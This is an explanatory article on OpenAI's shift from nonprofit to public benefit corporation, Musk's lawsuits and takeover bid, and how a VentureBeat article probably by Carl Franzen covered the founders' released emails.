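# Carl Franzen's coverage of OpenAI's restructuring and Elon Musk's lawsuit

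## OpenAI's structure and Franzen's reporting on it

Carl Franzen is the executive editor of VentureBeat, a technology news site whose readers are largely businesses that buy artificial intelligence. In early 2024 the site covered a dispute over control of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. VentureBeat's *OpenAI ‘intend[s] to move to dismiss all’ claims of Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2024) appeared six days after the suit and is the only article on the dispute that searches have traced to Franzen.

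The dispute went on for more than two years after that. OpenAI proposed to free its business from the charity that controls it, and Musk bid for the charity. OpenAI then decided to leave the charity in control, and it finished reorganizing the business in October 2025. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### The 2015 nonprofit

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which includes building it safely. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

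A nonprofit of this kind, known in the US tax code as a 501(c)(3), has no owners. People can donate to it but cannot buy shares, and whatever it earns must go toward its charitable purpose. That suited founders who wanted to do research without investors waiting for a return, but it made large sums hard to raise. OpenAI launched with talk of $1 billion in funding. According to figures it released in response to Musk's suit, which VentureBeat reported, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors.

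Meanwhile the research was getting more expensive. In a timeline published while Musk's case was in court, OpenAI (2024) put the turning point in early 2017, when its results led the founders to think they would need billions of dollars for compute, the processing power used to train AI models. By its account, Musk and the others agreed that summer that a for-profit was the next step, then fell out in the autumn when Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control. This is OpenAI's side of a dispute it was still fighting. Even without that account, roughly $135 million in donations clearly fell far short of the billions needed.

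### The for-profit arm of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited liability company that could take investors' money, give employees a financial stake and sell products. The OpenAI nonprofit controlled the subsidiary.

Shareholders in an ordinary company normally get a claim on its profits and a vote on who runs it. OpenAI's investors got a capped claim on profits and no such vote. The nonprofit's board governed the company, could hire or dismiss its chief executive, and had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors' interests. It could hold back a product it judged too dangerous to release, even if that reduced returns. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that investors had to accept an agreement advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

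In November 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive, the best-known use of its power. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman* quoted the announcement, in which the directors described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them. Investors had no say in the decision, and Microsoft, the largest of them, did not have a seat on the board.

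But the removal lasted only five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board gave way. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats. The board had the legal power to fire him, but could not make the decision stick against the wishes of both staff and funders. Eighteen months later, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) similarly concluded that a future board could "in theory" fire the leadership for straying from the mission, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely because the board was now much more tightly under his control. The claim about his control is an interpretation of the directors' loyalties, and nobody can check it until they face such a decision.

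### The profit cap

The 2019 structure was also unusual in capping what investors could earn, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples for later investors. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI abandons for-profit conversion, will remain under nonprofit control* (2025) also gives the figure of 100 and says the cap complicated fundraising.

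Suppose an investor puts in $10 million at a cap of 100 times. The most that stake can ever return is

$10 million × 100 = $1 billion.

If the stake's share of OpenAI's profits comes to $400 million over the years, the investor keeps all of it. If the share comes to $3 billion, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion. In general, an investor who invests *I* with returns capped at *c* times that amount, and whose uncapped share of profits would be *R*, receives the smaller of *R* and *c* × *I*. The nonprofit receives any excess.

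Very few investments return a hundred times the money, so a cap at that level would probably never have applied. It was meant for the unlikely case, which OpenAI's founders had in mind from the start, that the company would build AGI and earn more than any company ever has. The cap would then have sent a very large share of the proceeds to a charity with a duty to all of humanity.

The profit cap was a weaker protection for safety. It removed the incentive to pursue profit at the expense of caution only for investors who had already reached it, and for most of OpenAI's life nearly everyone who held a stake would have been far below it. The board's control was supposed to address this problem.

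Investors without a vote could still attach conditions to their money. ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash* (2025), citing the *New York Times*, reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of 2025. That restructuring removed the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that all shareholders, including the nonprofit, now hold regular equity that grows in proportion.

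### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) replaced OpenAI's capped-profit company. OpenAI set out its plan to convert the for-profit arm into a PBC on 27 December 2024. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, described the plan as creating a more conventional money-making corporation alongside a nonprofit arm.

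A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests. It pays taxes and issues shares like any other company, and, as Axios pointed out, it has no built-in limit on investors' returns. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the company names the public benefit in its founding certificate. The directors must then balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law does not specify how much weight each should get, and, as ProMarket noted, management decides how a PBC pursues its goals. If the directors get the balance badly wrong, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them over it.

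Under the 2019 structure, the mission took priority over profit. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that campaigned against the conversion, argued that the December 2024 plan would have ended that priority, since the new company's directors would at best have had to "balance" the mission against shareholders' interests. The coalition was not neutral, but OpenAI's own description agrees with it on this point. OpenAI (2025) described a PBC as a structure that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission," which is a weaker duty than putting the mission first.

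Either a charity or ordinary investors can control a public benefit corporation (PBC), so the label doesn't show who controls the company. OpenAI's December 2024 plan and its May 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit in charge both included a PBC, and a headline announcing that OpenAI "will become a public benefit corporation" fits either one. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company, received shares, hired a staff and run charitable programs in fields such as health care, education and science. Axios described that as the for-profit buying its freedom from the nonprofit with a big chunk of the company. Under the May decision, the nonprofit kept control and also got shares.

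### Why two attorneys general had a say

Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for giving away something valuable, but a charity has no shareholders, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for overseeing charities. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general because its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its offices in California.

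An attorney general reviewing a change like this one checks whether property given for a charitable purpose will keep serving that purpose, and whether the charity gets fair value for anything it gives up. Besides its cash, OpenAI's nonprofit had control over the company and a claim on all profit above the caps. Both are hard to price because their value depends on whether OpenAI builds AGI and what happens if it does.

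O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, reported that opponents of the conversion had petitioned both attorneys general to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI acknowledged its talks with the two offices when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the whole negotiation took 18 months and involved many lawyers and investment bankers.

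The attorneys general did not need Musk's lawsuit to act. PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that a federal judge dismissed his private suit after the jury found he had missed the filing deadline. By then, the two states had settled the terms on which OpenAI could reorganize.

### Franzen's articles on the dispute

Franzen mostly writes about new AI models, what they cost and what the companies behind them are doing. This is useful to the many VentureBeat readers who have to decide which models their employers should pay for. A lawsuit about a charity's founding promises is further from his usual subjects, but businesses that build products on OpenAI's models have an interest in who runs OpenAI.

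The March 2024 article covers OpenAI's first public answer to the suit, a blog post with old emails between Musk and the other founders. Best of AI's *OpenAI ‘intend[s] to move to dismiss all’ claims of Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2024), an entry on a site that collects AI news, dates the article to 6 March 2024 but doesn't name its author. The evidence for Franzen is indirect. The illustration came from Midjourney, an image generator that puts the user's account name at the start of its file names. This file name starts with "cfr0z3n", which matches Franzen's author page at VentureBeat. An editor could have supplied the picture for a colleague's story. Still, the author writes in the first person and mentions running the emails through "my custom GPT", so this is one person's piece rather than an unsigned staff report, and Franzen is by far the most likely author.

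Shubham Sharma, not Franzen, wrote VentureBeat's first report of the lawsuit. When Musk dropped that case and went to federal court in August 2024, VentureBeat ran "Elon Musk sues OpenAI again, alleging ‘Shakespearean’ betrayal of AI mission". TheNote's *AI & ML News* lists that story without an author, and nothing connects it to Franzen.

Searches turned up no articles by Franzen on the December 2024 plan, Musk's February 2025 bid, the May 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit in control, the restructuring completed in October 2025, or the 2026 trial. He may still have written about some of these, since a search can easily miss articles in a news site's archive.

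Only one article remains, from the first week of the lawsuit. It includes emails from 2015 to 2018 in which the founders discuss whether OpenAI would need a for-profit. The emails end before OpenAI had one, so neither the profit cap nor the nonprofit's control over the company comes up.

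## Musk's lawsuit and the emails Franzen published

Musk filed his first suit against OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He accused the company, Altman and Brockman of breaking a "founding agreement" that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology. His chief example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI had kept the model's internal design secret, though Musk alleged that Microsoft had access to it. The Daily Dot's *‘We’re sad that it’s come to this’* quoted his charge that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

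OpenAI (2024) answered five days later in a blog post signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other founders. They wrote that they would move to dismiss every claim, and they published four sets of old emails to support their side. The VentureBeat (2024) article, very probably by Franzen, came out the next day. It consists of a few paragraphs of comment, the emails in full and a summary by an AI tool. The emails are the most useful part, because readers can check the comment against them, and they don't support all of it.

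### Musk, Tesla and the "cash cow"

The author's main conclusion was that the emails "seem to show" Musk accepting that OpenAI would need a for-profit to raise enough money.

Three of the four sets of emails are about money. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. On 1 February 2018 he forwarded a message arguing that OpenAI could not keep up with Google on its existing funding. That December, ten months after leaving, he wrote that without a dramatic change OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google and its AI lab DeepMind. He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

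Only the forwarded message mentions a for-profit. Its sender, whose name OpenAI blacked out, thought a "for-profit pivot" would probably bring in a lot of investment, but worried that investors would push OpenAI in the wrong directions and that building a product would distract from research. The sender preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, Musk's car company, "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish its self-driving technology, Tesla would sell more cars and trucks, and the extra revenue would pay for AI research.

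Franzen credited this plan to Musk in VentureBeat, writing that he meant to use Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". The phrase came from a message someone else wrote, which Musk passed on with the comment that it was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivaling Google. OpenAI's post was more careful and stated that he had "forwarded" it. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post made the same mistake as Franzen. The mistake is small, since Musk plainly endorsed the idea and OpenAI's founders also recalled him proposing the merger.

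Franzen added that this version of a for-profit would have given Musk more control than the other founders, which is a fair inference because Musk ran Tesla. In OpenAI's post, the founders wrote that Musk not only demanded control but also wanted to be chief executive, and that he withheld funding during the negotiations, so Reid Hoffman, another backer, had to cover salaries. None of the four sets of emails supports those claims. In March 2024 they rested on the word of the people Musk was suing, who had also chosen which emails to release.

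### Sutskever's reason for becoming less open

The remaining exchange dates from 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch. Someone whose name OpenAI also removed had written to congratulate Musk on a rocket landing. The writer then objected to interviews in which Musk and OpenAI staff praised open-sourcing AI (publishing it for anyone to use and modify), arguing that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and Sutskever.

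Sutskever based his reply on two assumptions. The first was a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake, and the second was that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both hold, a lab that publishes everything does the difficult research for anyone with enough hardware, including people who will finish sooner because they skip the safety work. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

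Franzen introduced Sutskever's email as a "re-definition" of the word "open" and did not discuss its safety argument. Axios' *OpenAI uses Musk's emails to challenge his lawsuit* (2024) likewise described Musk as agreeing to move gradually away from open-source releases. OpenAI had encouraged that reading in the body of its post, where it started its quotation from Sutskever just after the safety argument and ended it just before a parenthesis. In that parenthesis, he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly medium term because it helped recruitment. With those parts restored, the email describes a plan for OpenAI to publish early on to attract researchers and hold back later because of the danger.

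This weakens Musk's claim about openness, since he agreed in writing that OpenAI could one day keep its science to itself. But Sutskever's reason for secrecy was that sharing the science could be dangerous, which wouldn't justify keeping a model's design secret to stay ahead of competitors. Musk's reply was also only one word, so it's unclear how much of the message he meant to endorse. And the exchange has no bearing on the other half of the alleged promise, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

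### The summary by a custom GPT

Franzen ends the article with an analysis of the emails by what he calls "my custom GPT Release Summarizer," a version of ChatGPT set up with instructions for a particular job. He was using an OpenAI product to explain OpenAI's side of a lawsuit. The article clearly labels the summary as the tool's work, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for reporting.

Much of the tool's output does not come from the emails. The lines about Albania's application to join the EU and farming in Kenya and India come from OpenAI's blog post, as do the donation totals, which appear nowhere else in the article. The tool restated OpenAI's account as fact, including the claim that its "commitment to its mission remains unwavering", which Musk disputed. It did not mention the founding agreement, GPT-4 or Microsoft, and a reader could not learn from it what the suit alleged.

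The summary also changed the meaning of some of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI planned to have every claim dismissed, which the summary described as "a desire to move past the dispute". OpenAI had written that a partner was raising farmers' incomes by making advice to them far cheaper, but the summary credited OpenAI's tools with improving agricultural productivity. It also omitted some of OpenAI's best material, such as the "Yup" and Musk's alleged demand for control. Franzen didn't comment on any of this, so a business reader who skipped the emails and read the summary would have read something close to a press release.

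### The missing agreement

Franzen was more skeptical about the lawsuit itself. He wrote that no founding agreement had been produced "that I've seen, save for some email exhibits." He acknowledged that courts have sometimes treated emails as contracts, but asked whether this was such a case.

The second doubt concerned the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company published in April 2018. Franzen wrote that it commits OpenAI to "Broadly distributed benefits" but "assiduously avoids" the words "open source" and "non-profit". "Assiduously" suggests that OpenAI left them out on purpose, but Franzen offered no evidence of that. A bigger problem is that Musk had left two months before the Charter appeared, and OpenAI later argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017. The Charter therefore cannot have been the promise that persuaded him to give.

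Franzen asked whether the emails would be enough to get the case dismissed. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI asked the court to closely supervise Musk's requests for internal documents because it feared he wanted a look at its technology. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before any judge decided whether the emails were enough.

### The refused injunction

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. That autumn, Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted three times the $44.6 million he had donated, or about $134 million, and an order forcing OpenAI to open-source its research. By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims. Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft was among the defendants.

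Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until a trial. Courts rarely grant these. The person asking must normally show that they will probably win, that waiting would cause harm no later payment could repair, that denying the order would hurt them more than granting it would hurt the other side, and that the order would serve the public. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk's request in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

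Most of Musk's requests failed. To support the allegation that OpenAI had forbidden its investors to fund competitors, his side offered three newspaper articles but no statement from any investor. Altman personally denied the allegation, saying that investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in a competitor, but were free to invest. The judge also noted that xAI had raised over $11 billion. Musk's complaint about two people with Microsoft ties on OpenAI's board came too late because both had already left. A claim of self-dealing failed because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis was still a member of OpenAI with the right to bring it.

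The request to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit was a much closer call. The parties disagreed over whether Musk's donations had created a contract or a charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that apart from emails "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists", so Franzen's first doubt, about the missing document, was correct. She called it "debatable" whether the emails were enough by themselves, and rated Musk's chance of winning on this claim a "toss-up".

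The emails Musk submitted also complicate the article's main reading, that he had not pushed back on a for-profit. In September 2017 he told the other founders, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He wrote that he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge accepted such messages as some evidence that OpenAI had sought donations based on a commitment. She weighed them against evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Both can be true, since he may have objected mainly to a for-profit that other people would run.

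OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which the judge quoted and the article never mentioned, is a better source on Franzen's second doubt. It states that OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person" and will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is far closer to what Musk described than the Charter is, but "seek to" and "when applicable" still give OpenAI a lot of room to keep a particular model closed.

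Gonzalez Rogers thought that if a trust did exist, most of the other considerations favored Musk. She wrote that the public suffers serious and irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit, but added in a footnote that Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of such harm. She offered to hold an early trial on the charity claim in autumn 2025, but the trial began the following spring.

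### The trial

Jury selection started in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Shortly before, Musk dropped his fraud claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. His remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit it would be unfair to keep). Neither required a signed founding agreement, so the lack of one, which Franzen had noticed, mattered less than it had in 2024.

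Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly summed up the case as "You can't steal a charity." According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Molo argued that Altman and Brockman had taken $38 million in donations and built an $800 billion business on them. The judge's 2025 order put the donations at more than $44 million. The nonprofit still owned about a quarter of that business, but Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. He had obtained a journal from OpenAI's early years in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He also used Altman's brief removal in 2023 to attack Altman's honesty, and told jurors in closing that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman.

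OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had needed a different structure to compete with Google. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and that, when they refused, he stopped funding OpenAI, tried to fold it into Tesla and left it for dead. He sued only once OpenAI was succeeding and he had a competitor to promote. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, in her closing argument, described Musk as a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates".

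Reports disagree on how much money was at stake. The Decoder (2026) gave $134 billion, while Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* put it above $180 billion. Capital Brief also reported that Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the conversion undone. The figures may differ partly because Musk changed his list of remedies on 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) quoted OpenAI's complaint of a "legal ambush".

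The $134 billion figure came from C. Paul Wazzan, an expert witness for Musk, who calculated that this much of OpenAI's value traced back to Musk's donations. It is about 3,000 times the $44.6 million Musk gave, and a thousand times what he had asked for in 2024. The calculation received only brief scrutiny, because Wazzan had been on the stand for an hour, in a part of the trial that the judge heard without the jury, when the clerk announced that the jurors had finished deliberating.

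### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, starting when he knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that he had grounds to sue. He filed the federal complaint in August 2024, so the cut-offs were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively.

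The result therefore depended on which event had put Musk on notice. OpenAI pointed to the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019, both well before the cut-offs. Musk pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which came after them. He argued that the breach was incomplete or unknown to him until that deal removed the profit caps, though by other accounts the 2025 restructuring removed them. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the question herself because the facts were in dispute.

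In his VentureBeat article, Franzen treated the emails as evidence of what the founders had agreed. He did not foresee that Musk's old correspondence would also be awkward for Musk at trial, where his part in the for-profit talks of 2017 and 2018 bore on what he knew and when. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) singled out those talks, in which Musk had sought a majority stake and "unilateral control", when explaining the verdict. Knowing that his colleagues wanted a for-profit is not quite the same as knowing that they had broken a trust, but it made Musk's claim to have found out only in 2023 harder to believe.

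The jury's role was advisory, and the judge accepted its finding the same day, citing substantial evidence. The jurors did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether anyone had betrayed it, so Franzen's question about the emails remained the "toss-up" it had been in 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire away its staff.

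Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". The jurors did reject Musk's account of the timing, which was a factual dispute, but they made no finding that OpenAI had kept its promises. Musk, quoted in The American Bazaar, dismissed the result as "a calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, though no jury or judge has found that they did.

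Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Molo confirmed the plan. Searches up to early December 2026 found no report that he had filed the appeal. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice that reached the Ninth Circuit in July, but it belongs to a separate case in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking its trade secrets.

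## Musk's takeover bid and the decision to keep nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published the first version of the conversion that Musk asked the court to stop. It dropped that version on 5 May 2025. Between those dates, Musk offered to buy what the nonprofit owned.

### Putting a price on control

Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business in exchange for shares in a new public benefit corporation. The board was still evaluating the plan when Ghaffary reported it, and the main difficulty was deciding how many shares the nonprofit would receive. Six weeks later, according to AllSides' *Elon Musk Offers $97.4B For OpenAI* (2025), the board was still valuing OpenAI's operations.

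The nonprofit had to get fair value for its control and for its claim on profit above the caps, but neither had ever traded on a market. Any figure the board chose was also open to suspicion, because any shares given to the nonprofit would not go to investors and employees, and because Altman sat on the nonprofit's board while running the company that was trying to separate from it.

An outside offer of $97.4 billion makes it harder for directors to defend selling the same property to insiders for much less.

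### The offer of 10 February 2025

Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025) gave the exact sum as $97.375 billion. The bidders were xAI and a group of investment firms, including Valor, Atreides and Vy.

Reports differed on what the group was offering to buy. O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*, wrote for the Associated Press (AP) that the group wanted to buy OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Altman Says ‘No Thank You’ to Musk-Led Group’s OpenAI Bid* (2025) said the group wanted the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. DeepLearning.AI's *Musk Complicates OpenAI’s Plan* was the most exact, describing an offer for the nonprofit's assets. A charity has no shares to sell, so a buyer can only take over what it owns, which in this case included control of the for-profit arm. Microsoft and the other investors would have kept their claims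 on that company's profits.

The same article set the bid against OpenAI's valuation in late 2024 and found that it came to more than 60 percent. Investors had valued the company at $157 billion that October, so

$97.4 billion ÷ $157 billion ≈ 62%.

By February that valuation was already out of date. Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, reported that OpenAI was negotiating an investment from SoftBank at a valuation of around $300 billion. On that basis,

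$97.4 billion ÷ $300 billion ≈ 32%.

The two percentages show how much of the new PBC the nonprofit would have needed to match Musk's bid. They don't show whether the bid was generous, because the valuations cover the whole business and Musk was bidding only for the nonprofit's part of it. If the board had planned to give the nonprofit a quarter of the shares, they would have been worth about $39 billion at the October valuation, less than half of Musk's offer. At a $300 billion valuation, they would have been worth $75 billion, still more than $22 billion short. Ghaffary and Metz (2025), in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*, therefore suggested that the bid might have raised the minimum price, even though the board rejected it.

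OpenAI's answer to this was that its directors owed their duty to the mission and could refuse any price from a buyer they thought would serve it badly, as Fortune's *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI* (2025) explained. That is a good reason not to sell to Musk, but it doesn't justify letting OpenAI's own investors have control for less, which was the risk in the December plan.

A better objection is that Musk's figure was poor evidence of what the assets were worth. He ran a competitor, so he might have offered extra to take over a rival or get in its way. And if he expected the board to refuse, he risked very little by naming a high price.

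### "Not for sale"

Altman rejected the offer on X within hours and made a counteroffer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's figure. At a conference in Paris the next day, he called Musk "a competitor who is not able to beat us in the market" and said Musk had tried to buy OpenAI instead, with no regard for its mission, according to AllSides. CMSWire reported that Altman also thought Musk was trying to slow OpenAI down.

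In a statement quoted by Law360, Musk's bidding group promised to restore OpenAI as a "safety-focused, open-source force for good". Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told AP that the group would turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research lab.

On 12 February, two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers told the court in California that he would withdraw it if the board would "take the ‘for sale’ sign off its assets by halting its conversion", according to AM 590 The Answer's *Musk says he'll withdraw $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI*. Otherwise, the lawyers wrote, the charity should receive "what an arms-length buyer will pay", meaning a buyer with no connection to the seller. The board did not take up the offer and unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February.

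The filing suggests that Musk cared more about stopping the conversion than about owning OpenAI, but this preference fits both accounts of his motive. A founder trying to rescue a charity would want the conversion stopped, and so would a competitor who knew OpenAI needed it to raise money. Goldman's headline leaned toward the second account, describing legal confusion and nervous investors as "probably just what he wants".

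Each side also had a weak point. Investment firms normally expect a return, which a nonprofit research lab can't pay, so it's hard to see what Musk's partners would have got for their share of the $97 billion. OpenAI's claim that it was "not for sale" was awkward because its board was deciding how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up control.

### VentureBeat's question to customers

VentureBeat's *Would you stop using OpenAI if Elon Musk took it over?* (2025) covered the bid on the day it became public. Its casual opening ("almost never a dull moment on the AI beat") resembles the tone of the March 2024 article. But the 2025 article's author remains unconfirmed, so it can't count as Franzen's view of the bid.

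The opening, which Kowatek reposted, relies on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the bid, not on a statement from OpenAI. It correctly says that the offer went to the nonprofit's board, but it describes the for-profit subsidiary as what was for sale. This shorthand is reasonable for readers who buy from the subsidiary, but it obscures that the seller would be a charity, which is why the price mattered.

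The article also sets aside the "long and messy history" between Musk and Altman. AP's report opened with that dispute and then gave each man's position. VentureBeat's headline is about what a change of owner would mean for customers, a fair question for a business publication. CMSWire, which also writes for businesses, suggested that a takeover could change service agreements and prices, and that Musk might favor free, open-source tools over products for companies. It added that his promises about safety and openness could appeal to some buyers.

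### From voting rights to full control

Four days after the board refused the bid, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights in the new company. Such rights let one shareholder outvote others who own more shares. The nonprofit could then have blocked another hostile bid even with a minority stake, and OpenAI could have answered the criticism that it was abandoning its mission.

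This was already a retreat from the December plan, and pressure from elsewhere was growing. In April more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. They called the conversion a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025).

OpenAI backed down on 5 May, announcing in a post signed by its board chair, Bret Taylor, that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder in the PBC. Capital Brief's *OpenAI drops for-profit plans, restructures under nonprofit control* added that the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's board and be the company's largest shareholder. OpenAI's post said only that it would be "a large shareholder", with a stake "supported by independent financial advisors".

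Much of the December plan survived, including the PBC and the end of the profit cap. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) had a headline that suggested a bigger change, but the article explained that OpenAI had already planned the PBC and was giving up the company's independence from the nonprofit. AP's report, carried by Fortune (2025), began by saying that OpenAI was reversing a plan to turn itself into a for-profit business. That opening alone might have led readers to think that OpenAI would no longer have a for-profit company, though the article later explained the PBC.

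AP took the reason for the change from Altman's letter to employees, which credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The letter doesn't mention Musk's bid or lawsuit, and refers to his side only by naming xAI, alongside Anthropic, as an AI lab that had chosen to be a PBC. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* pointed out that either attorney general could have blocked the conversion, which Musk had no power to do. But Musk had made the nonprofit's control look expensive. Altman wrote, "This is not a sale," and OpenAI didn't have to put a price on control that it left with the nonprofit.

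### Altman's case for the new structure

The letter's main argument was that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. OpenAI was already limiting how much people could use its systems because it couldn't meet demand. Altman also wanted the nonprofit to become the largest and most effective in history, with shares that would grow in value with the company.

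He gave a separate reason for ending the profit cap. It had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", he wrote, but not with many strong competitors. This is only half convincing, because investors will never reach the cap if competition keeps profits down. Removing it matters only if OpenAI earns the enormous profits the cap was designed for, and then the investors' extra money comes out of the nonprofit's share.

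In return the nonprofit got shares that pay off at any level of profit. A simplified example shows the trade. Let *C* be the most that all investors together could receive under their caps, *P* the total profit available to pay out, and *q* the nonprofit's share of the new company. Under the caps the nonprofit receives *P* − *C*, or nothing if *P* is smaller than *C*. With ordinary shares it receives *q* × *P*. The two are equal when

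*P* = *C* ÷ (1 − *q*).

If the caps added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit owned a quarter of the shares, both arrangements would pay the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI made about $1.33 trillion. If OpenAI made $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $125 billion from its shares and nothing under the caps. If OpenAI made $4 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1 trillion from its shares, compared with $3 trillion under the caps. Owning shares therefore leaves the nonprofit better off in the likelier cases, but much worse off if OpenAI makes the very large profits the cap was meant for.

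Altman wrote little about safety in the letter. He discussed it under his third goal, delivering beneficial AGI, where he said OpenAI was proud of its record. He cited its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), its red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave before release) and its published rules for how models should act. He wrote, "As AI accelerates, our commitment to safety grows stronger." He did not say who could stop a release, or whether the PBC's directors would have to put safety ahead of profit.

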